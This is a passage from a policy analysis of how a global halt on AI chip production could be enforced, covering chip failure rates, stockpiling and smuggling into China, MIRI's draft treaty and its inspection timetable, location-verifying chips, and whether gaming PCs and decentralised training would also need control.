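At the low failure rate, decay hardly matters. Ten years after chip production ended, the rival could still do a 10^26 run in three weeks. The high rate helps the blocker more, but better algorithms could cancel the gain. If the rival loses 30% of its chips a year while the computation it needs falls threefold, its useful training capacity grows by a factor of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 each year. Failures would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips every year to cancel a threefold fall. Algorithms might improve more slowly after a halt, but at a 30% failure rate, even a 1.5-fold yearly fall would be enough to maintain the rival's useful training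 capacity.

The constant failure rates are a simplification, because electronic equipment tends to fail more often when it is new, less often for some years, and then more often again as parts wear out. The industry has little experience of this last stage with modern AI chips, because it has existed at this scale only since 2023. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a data-centre chip at three to six years but says the exact figure is controversial. If many chips failed around the seventh or eighth year, the ten-year figures for the low rate would be too high.

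How long chips stay in use also depends on whether newer ones are for sale. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips since the V100, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Owners moved to newer chips while the old ones still worked, because the newer ones did more work for the same money and electricity. If there were no newer chips, owners would keep the old ones running and take better care of them, since a working, irreplaceable H100 would be worth far more than $30,000.

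### Spares and storage

A rival can slow the decline by keeping some chips as spares. Suppose it owns 150,000 chips and runs 100,000. If 9% of the running chips fail each year, it has to replace 9,000 annually, so its 50,000 spares would keep the cluster at full size for five and a half years. If 30% fail each year, the spares would last less than two years.

A rival could also leave its chips unused until it was ready. Heat, constant load and repeated warming and cooling cause much of the damage to electronics, and stored chips avoid them. A rival that stored all its chips for ten years and then did one 54-day run would lose between 1% and 5% of them during the run. It would also lose some in storage to corrosion or aging seals and batteries, but there seems to be little public data on how many. Newer liquid-cooled servers have more parts that could deteriorate.

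A rival can't run experiments on stored chips, so storage suits one that can copy or steal its method. A rival that had to invent the method would need to run its chips for years and accept losing some of them.

### What a pile of chips still needs

Stockpiled AI chips can't train anything without other resources, most obviously electricity. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips are rated for, because the servers, network and cooling also use power. A cluster of 150,000 H100s needs about 200 megawatts. A rich country could get that by taking it from other users, but a small company could not easily get it unnoticed. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, so a stockpile of A100s would need about three times as much power as B200s to do the same work.

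The chips also need a network. Cables, switches and similar parts brought Nvidia $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, about 11% of its data-centre revenue. A rival who took over a working data centre would get the network with it, but one who collected loose chips would have to find tens of thousands of matching parts. This is less of a problem with the newest chips, because Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that are already wired together. A rival with a few of these racks would have a small cluster as soon as it could power them. The chips in one rack draw about 72 kilowatts, before overheads.

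Memory limits what a stock of old chips can do, because HBM is built into the chip's package and nobody can add more later. This matters most for running models. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an iXBT report on Epoch AI's work, explains that Epoch compares chips by how many requests from AI agents they could serve at once. Agents are models that carry out long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory. By this measure, one of the newest Blackwell chips equals eight H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), although its advantage in arithmetic speed is much smaller. These figures are calculated, and in a test with one large model the Blackwell chip reached only about half its calculated speed.

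By that count, Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents. So a rival with H100s could train a model about as fast as a rival with the same number of H100-equivalents in newer chips, but it could run fewer copies of the result. To judge how dangerous a stock was, a blocker would need to know which chips were in it as well as how many.

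Repair becomes harder every year after a halt. Engineers can replace a fan, a power supply or a cable, but a failed AI chip usually has to go back to a factory or be scrapped. The failure rate understates the damage because chips work in groups. At a failure rate of 9% a year, each chip has a 62% chance of surviving five years, but the chance that all eight chips in a server survive is about 2% (0.62 to the power of eight). Nearly every server would have at least one failed chip, and the owner would have to take working chips from some servers to repair others.

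This is tedious work, but any competent data-centre crew could do it, and it would yield almost as many complete servers as the surviving chips allow. A blocker could make it harder by also stopping the sale of the boards, cables and cooling parts that the chips depend on. Many of those parts have other uses and many manufacturers, so such a ban would be easier to evade than a ban on the chips.

### Stockpiling before the rules change

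Chinese companies have stocked up whenever they expected the United States to tighten its chip controls. In October 2022 the American government banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia then designed two weaker versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed just inside the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with about $1 billion (100,000 A800s) to be delivered that year and $4 billion in 2024. The government banned both chips that October, which probably stopped most of the orders because the 2024 deliveries were not yet due.

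The same thing happened with the H20, the still weaker chip that followed. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million of them to China in 2024, all legally. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so that was about 150,000 H100-equivalents, the same as the one per cent in the worked example. In April 2025, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. The government restricted the chip that same month, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of it that spring. At Epoch's average price of about $11,400, that would be about 400,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

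In both cases buyers ordered much more than they received. Nvidia was already selling everything it could make, so a buyer could get extra chips only if other customers got fewer. In the months before the ban, the H20's share of Nvidia's sales was no higher than it had been the year before. A sold-out industry therefore gives some protection against last-minute stockpiling by one country, but it doesn't affect the chips that country has already bought.

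DeepSeek shows how useful chips bought before a ban can be. According to its technical report, the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s over about two months. It released V3, which became the basis for DeepSeek-R1, in December 2024, more than a year after selling H800s to China became illegal. The ban didn't affect chips already in the country, and DeepSeek needed only a very small number of them. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, as some people thought at the time, because controls can only affect later sales, and Chinese developers have since complained about the shortage. But for the first year or two after any cut in supply, a blocker should expect the rival to keep working with the chips it already bought.

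A global halt would face a larger version of the same problem. Everybody would want chips before the deadline, and the factories would run at full speed until then. If the blocker had announced in mid-2026 that production would stop at the end of the year, buyers would have received another 14 to 19 million H100-equivalents by then, increasing the total ever sold by about half.

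## Could the installed chips be found and held?

A blocker that stopped chip production would still have to find the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that people already own and make sure that nobody used them to train an AGI. The fullest published plan for this is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025. It has the text of each article, a commentary, and a timetable for tracking down clusters of different sizes. Scher and colleagues call the treaty's numbers best guesses that need further study.

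### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

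The upper limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so the treaty would forbid training models as large as some that companies have already released. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many of those are free to download. Nobody can recall the downloadable models, but the treaty could still stop people from making large changes to them.

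Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are. The treaty therefore defines a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on one task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be a covered cluster. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so home computers would not form a cluster just by being online.

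Each country would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, register it and gather the chips at declared sites. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical staff's approval. A large data centre could stay where it was, under the same owner, once inspectors had installed their equipment. Chips from small clusters would move to a bigger site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

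At the declared sites, inspectors would watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the owner's description of it. Running finished models would remain legal. With the methods of 2025, chips need to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. The chips could then still answer users' questions but would be very poor at training. If inspectors couldn't tell what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off until they could.

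The 16-chip limit is based on how long a small cluster would take to exceed the training limits. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s each, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, which an owner could do in secret, but two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Few private individuals own that many chips. Scher and colleagues accept that such small clusters would be hard to find and that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

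The limit on further training looks weaker. The same sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone without a covered cluster could download a strong model and retrain it beyond the legal limit.

### How hard is a cluster to find?

Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, so the timetable starts with them. This table combines the deadlines with the time each cluster would need to break the training limits.

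| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Register by | Most useful methods inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, owners' reports |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, undercover purchases |
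| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments to owners, undercover purchases |

A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines and substations that supply it. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would itself be visible. The owner could also put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds that inspectors should check declared data centres for hidden rooms, because a hidden cluster would be hard to spot from outside if its heat and electricity use were part of a much larger total.

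Infrared satellite images help find data centres, because a busy one stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may confuse them with other industrial buildings. An inspector would have to visit the site to be sure.

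In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined where each method stops working. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, gives off the same amount of heat and needs large cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

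Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Data centres use power at a steady rate around the clock. Between 335 and 1,325 of them worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. At a tenth of a megawatt there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and they are hard to tell apart from millions of other business customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their evidence for this dividing line is thin because it comes from one programme, by Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in satellite images. The programme found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies might do better, since they have better images and can combine them with other information.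 But a government that carefully hid a site could defeat methods that work on ordinary companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

To find smaller clusters, investigators would ask Nvidia and the server makers whom they sold to, and ask the technicians who install cooling systems where they worked. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips, pose as black-market buyers, and offer asylum to informants from other countries. Using public records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in its count to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that hold the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the stock, although it was not meant to include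 smaller ones.

The timetable is an optimistic estimate. It assumes that governments are tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, and that most chips sit in a few large clusters. The second assumption is based on a curve that Scher and colleagues fitted to data on known supercomputers, so it leaves out any that governments have kept secret. The last deadline also conflicts with the treaty's 120-day limit, because a country that registered its smallest covered clusters in the second year would have missed that limit by more than a year.

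Stored chips would be even harder to find, because they use no electricity and give off no heat. The servers for 100,000 H100s would fill roughly 2,000 cubic metres, about the size of a small warehouse. Satellites and power records would not help find them, so the blocker would have to depend on sales records, informants and luck. The rival would expose the chips when it eventually switched them on, but it could then reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Repeating Grok 4's training would take 58 days, long enough for somebody to notice. The rival would also need a building with enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips, which is much harder to hide than the boxes.

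### What has already leaked

Smuggling is the best evidence of how well chips stay where governments want them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), put the number for 2024 alone between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

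The median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates diversion in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guessed that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion, then allowed for false allegations and chips that never reached China, to get 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by what each probably sold, which gives 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. The detection rate, for example, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

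The amount also seems to be rising. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. In a later study listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China had reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had reported sending only $0.6 billion. Countries often record trade differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but a blocker could use such gaps to decide where to look.

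In the largest prosecution, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company is not a defendant, and its co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the case held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than training Grok 4 would need, although prosecutors specify only $510 million of the servers in the indictment as having reached China.

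According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for an American official who had come to check that the real ones were still in storage. If that is true, an inspector would have to switch on the servers, not just count them, and make them do a calculation that only the right chips could finish in time.

Even a small sale can supply enough chips for a banned training run. A plea deal over a company called Hao Global covered a sale of 1,776 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in six and a half days. Many other sales are smaller. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Satellites would not help find so few chips, yet 300 H100s could do a banned training run in 39 days.

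These figures probably overstate what would leak under a treaty that China had joined. Dealers can advertise smuggled chips openly in China because selling them is legal there, but the treaty would require the Chinese police to shut these dealers down. That would help little if the Chinese government itself were the rival, or if another country took over the trade.

### Chips that report where they are

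A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip that reports its location or use, or lets an authority restrict it. Location can be checked by timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Scher and Thiergart think that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent such tampering.

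A missing answer is harder to interpret, because the chip could be stolen, broken or switched off. If 9% of chips fail each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would have 9,000 stop answering each year through failure alone, and somebody would have to inspect them all.

Remote shut-off could work in two ways. An authority might send the chip an order to stop, but this fails if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet. Alternatively, the chip might need a new licence at regular intervals and stop without one. Koopmanschap and Barten list this design, called offline licensing, among the measures in several proposals. It suits a blocker better, because a missing chip would eventually stop by itself.

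Neither feature is ready for use against a government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones might take months. A year later, they knew of no significant progress. Existing chips would then need refitting, which they think might take one to two years, or replacement, which might take four. The whole process could take three to nine years. Until then, an owner could avoid new restrictions by refusing a software update, so the treaty would begin with people stationed in the buildings.

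American law is moving towards the weaker kind of feature. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

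The company has since partly changed its public position. Around the start of December 2026 it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the same day, the head of an AI safety campaign group gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance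 of passing.

The act would still fall well short of what a blocker needs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the government up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Regular audits at the buyer's site would count as one, so the chips might not need any new feature. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the owner could move illegal chips elsewhere before an expected audit. The alleged dummy servers suggest this worry is reasonable. The rule also would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

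### Monitoring, switching off or destroying

Once a blocker has found the chips, it can watch them, switch them off or destroy them. These options differ mainly in breakout time, which is how long others would have to intervene. If a government with a million H100-equivalents on its territory expelled the inspectors and tried to repeat Grok 4's training, the computation alone would take 5.8 days. The other times in the table are rough guesses.

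| What the blocker has done | What the government must do first | Time until the run is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Left the chips running under inspection | Load its own software | About a week |
| Left them running on slow cables | Find and install a fast network | Weeks to months |
| Switched them off and sealed them | Break the seals and restart | Weeks |
| Destroyed them but left the factories | Make 100,000 new chips | Six months to a year |
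| Destroyed them and the supply chain | Rebuild an industry | A decade or more |

The table assumes that the government already knows how to train the model, and training would take longer if it had to experiment first. If AGI needed 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, the run would take a year and seven months on a million chips, and the difference between watching the chips and switching them off would hardly matter. But if 10^24 FLOP were enough, those chips would finish the run in 17 minutes. Switching them off would then gain only the time it takes to restart them, so the blocker would have to destroy them.

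If the monitoring cameras go dark, every other country knows at once that something is wrong, whereas a hidden cluster gives no warning. But the treaty's procedures are slow for this purpose. A country that faces a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and by then a million chips could have almost repeated Grok 4's training. Other governments could act sooner on their own, but only if the treaty let them do so without waiting for the reply.

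Gathering the chips in a few places has a similar drawback. It makes them easier to watch and to disable in an emergency, but it also lets a government quickly seize its country's whole stock. The slow cables look like the best compromise, because people could still use existing models, while a rival would have to rebuild its network before it could train a new one. The blocker would have to control fast switches and cables as well as chips, and the plan would depend on nobody finding a way to train well over slow links.

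### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Inspecting hundreds of sites is normal in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, about as many as there are data centres above 10 megawatts. It uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The 1993 convention banning chemical weapons required countries to declare their production sites. They declared 97 and have since destroyed most of them under inspection. Inspectors also work in private businesses. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present.

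Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected secret sites, on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the whole Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this because its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Under the draft, the United States and China would have to rely mostly on their own spies to check on each other.

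Spies have mattered in nuclear inspection too. Governments gave the IAEA intelligence about Iran's secret enrichment work and North Korea's undeclared plutonium, and inspectors followed it up. The nuclear treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Other countries have lived with those failures, but a blocker who believes that a single superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept even one failure.

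AI chips are also harder to monitor than plutonium. Plutonium is radioactive and has few uses, and an inspector can seal it in a container and come back a year later. A sealed AI chip is useless to its owner, so inspectors have to let it run and know what it is calculating. Intelligence agencies and armies own large clusters and won't want foreigners near them. The draft would allow lighter access at these sites, even though a government would put a secret project there.

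Also, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The 1963 test ban allowed underground explosions because they were hard to detect. A chip treaty could ignore clusters below about 1,000 chips for the same reason. That might have been safe with the algorithms of 2025, but if the computation needed falls threefold a year, 1,000 chips will do in 2030 what took about 240,000 in 2025.

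## Would gaming PCs, phones and other ordinary computers need control too?

If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a few gamers will eventually own enough between them. MIRI's plans leave household computers alone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the companion page to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, promises "minimal impact on consumer hardware". The draft treaty allows up to sixteen H100s, and few private people own that many. Whether it is safe to leave home computers alone depends on how much AI work they can do, individually or together.

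### One machine at a time

The companion page compares AI chips only with general-purpose processors. Gaming cards are much closer to AI chips, because Nvidia builds both from similar parts, including units for multiplying matrices. The laptop and phone speeds here are rough because Apple doesn't publish them.

| Device | Speed at 16-bit precision (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other machines |
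|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s within a server, 50 GB/s between servers |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 420 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s (home internet upload) |
| MacBook Pro with M4 Max chip | about 18 | up to 128 GB | 550 GB/s | the same |
| iPhone 16 Pro | about 2 | 8 GB | about 60 GB/s | the same or slower |

An RTX 5090 does 42% as much arithmetic as an H100 and cost under $2,500 in 2025, so it gives about five times as much arithmetic per dollar. Companies still pay $30,000 for the H100 because of its memory and links to other chips. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, nearly 7,000 times slower than the cable between two servers and 120,000 times slower than the link between two H100s in the same box. Pluralis, a company that wants to train models on volunteers' machines, puts the gap between the internet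 and a data centre at only 100 to 1,000 times in *Decentralized Training Looms*, but that assumes much faster connections than most homes have.

### Adding them all up

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics industry, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Five years at that rate would put 175 million cards in people's PCs. A popular mid-range card, the RTX 4060, does about 60 trillion operations a second, or 6% of an H100. If that card is typical, the world's desktop cards add up to roughly 10 million H100-equivalents. Laptops with their own graphics chips might add another 5 million. The total could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because many cards are older and weaker and some owners have thrown theirs away.

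Consumer graphics cards have a third or a half as much computing power as the world's AI chips, which totaled about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If a blocker seized every AI chip, the remaining gaming cards would have nearly as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had in mid-2025.

Phones matter less than you might expect given how many there are. About five billion smartphones are in use, and if the average one does a trillion operations a second, together they equal about 5 million H100s. But hardly any have enough memory to help train a large model, and training would drain batteries that their owners need.

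The best gaming cards are a more realistic concern. A monthly survey has found Nvidia's RTX 4090 in about 1% of PCs that use Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Steam has over 130 million monthly users, which suggests at least a million of these cards. Together they would have the computing power of over 300,000 H100s, three times that of the cluster in the Grok 4 example.

### Why the total overstates the threat

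In a data centre, the chips update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) worked out what would happen if home computers trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in the simplest way. With a full copy of the model on every machine, each would have to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits after each batch of data:

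2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 720,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 of these updates, so the training would take some 5,000 years.

With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each machine works alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, which cuts the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. That brings 5,000 years down to about ten. Developers can also round each number from 32 bits to 4, which makes the messages eight times smaller, and send only the largest quarter of the changes. Together, these methods would cut the time spent exchanging data to about four months, and much of that wouldn't delay training because the machines could keep calculating while the data travel. But nobody has yet combined all these methods on a model that large.

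The model also has to fit in memory. Stored at 16 bits per number, 671 billion parameters take up 1.3 terabytes, about forty times the memory of an RTX 5090. Developers can split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its partial results to the next. This suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines must pass on but quadruples the arithmetic they do in between. Pluralis shrinks this data up to a hundredfold, and has used a network of volunteers to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

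Training a model across separate groups of chips takes extra computation. With DiLoCo, going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI calculates that if the loss keeps growing at the same rate, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as the same run in one data centre.

If a rival recruited 10,000 RTX 5090 owners who each ran their card for half the day, the network would do the useful work of 350 H100s, assuming nominal speed and the sixfold loss. It would need 45 years to match Grok 4's training run, but only 33 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run.

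Recruiting those owners would probably be harder than writing the software. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. Its network peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020, when many people lent their computers to coronavirus research. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to what training GPT-4 took. Folding@home could advertise, but a rival that asked the public to help build a banned AGI would reveal the project to the blocker. Paying people would attract more of them but leave records. A rival could also take over strangers' computers, as criminals have done to mine cryptocurrency, but some owners would notice the noise, the heat and the electricity bill, and security companies already look for this kind of software.

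### How far decentralised training has come

The largest models trained from scratch over the internet are INTELLECT-1 from the American company Prime Intellect, Consilience 40B from Nous Research, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training them took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP each, and the upper figure is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

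None of this shows that gaming PCs can do the job. Prime Intellect's technical report says that INTELLECT-1 ran on up to fourteen servers at a time, with eight H100s each, across three continents. The servers worked separately for about 38 minutes, then took about 7 minutes to share their results. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as a much smaller one that Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of computation. Training across distant servers therefore works with a modest penalty, but the hardware here came from data centres.

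Decentralised training runs have grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with about 5x for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because developers would run out of willing participants. As a high-end comparison, it uses Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would buy a site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run, so a network that paid its members as well as Bitcoin does could in principle reach the frontier. Epoch AI thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but expects them to stay behind the largest companies for the rest of this decade.

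Even so, all three of the largest decentralised runs were big enough to need inspectors' approval under the MIRI draft treaty, and Consilience 40B came close to the size the treaty would ban. The fastest network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s while training a model with 72 billion parameters. That is 300 times slower than a leading data centre, but the network would still pass 10^24 FLOP in thirteen days. If growth of 20x a year continued through 2026, the largest decentralised run would now be around 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also concludes that such projects limit what any rule can achieve if it relies on training taking place in large data centres.

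Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that suits scattered machines unusually well. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so the machines that do it rarely need to communicate with each other and can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way with over 800 machines. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the parameters. But Prime Intellect started from a finished model that Alibaba had released, and it trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

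Large companies are also learning to spread a training run over several of their own sites, mostly to find enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from community training over the internet, which seems right, because the two pose different problems for anyone trying to block a run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would be among the largest power users in its region. Inspectors wouldn't have to search homes to find these sites, but they would have to compare the sites' work to tell whether it was part of the same run.

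### Frontier models on a home computer

A person can run a finished model at home without volunteers or a network. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090 gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models in the world in December 2024, scored 52. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

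The pattern continued in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, matched the medium setting of GPT-5, then eight months old. It runs on a MacBook when its parameters are rounded to save space. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the model's successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored the same as the strongest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

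These scores overstate small models' abilities in some ways. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, because a small model has less room to store what it has read. A user with an internet connection can make up for some of the missing facts by letting the model search the web. Small models can also be slow. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the August model takes nearly 29 minutes per task on a newer and harder version of the index, about twice as long as comparable models. It scores only 20 on that version, but that score can't be compared with the earlier 52 because the tests changed.

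The models that laptops can run have also improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracked the best downloadable model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026, while the best model's score on the index used in the post rose from 10 to 47. The post describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The improvement is still hard to dispute, and none of it came from new hardware.

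### When the model can do AI research

MIRI's draft can leave inference mostly uncontrolled only while no model is dangerous just to run. If somebody trains a model that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, Scher and colleagues would control inference too, which they expect to need "more invasive measures".

The home computer makes that problem worse. Their ban on research relies partly on how few people can contribute to frontier AI, which they estimate at only thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview and watch. If a model with those people's skills can run on a gaming card, anyone who owns the card has a research assistant. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that could happen within about a year of the first model with those skills, if developers keep releasing small models that anyone can download.

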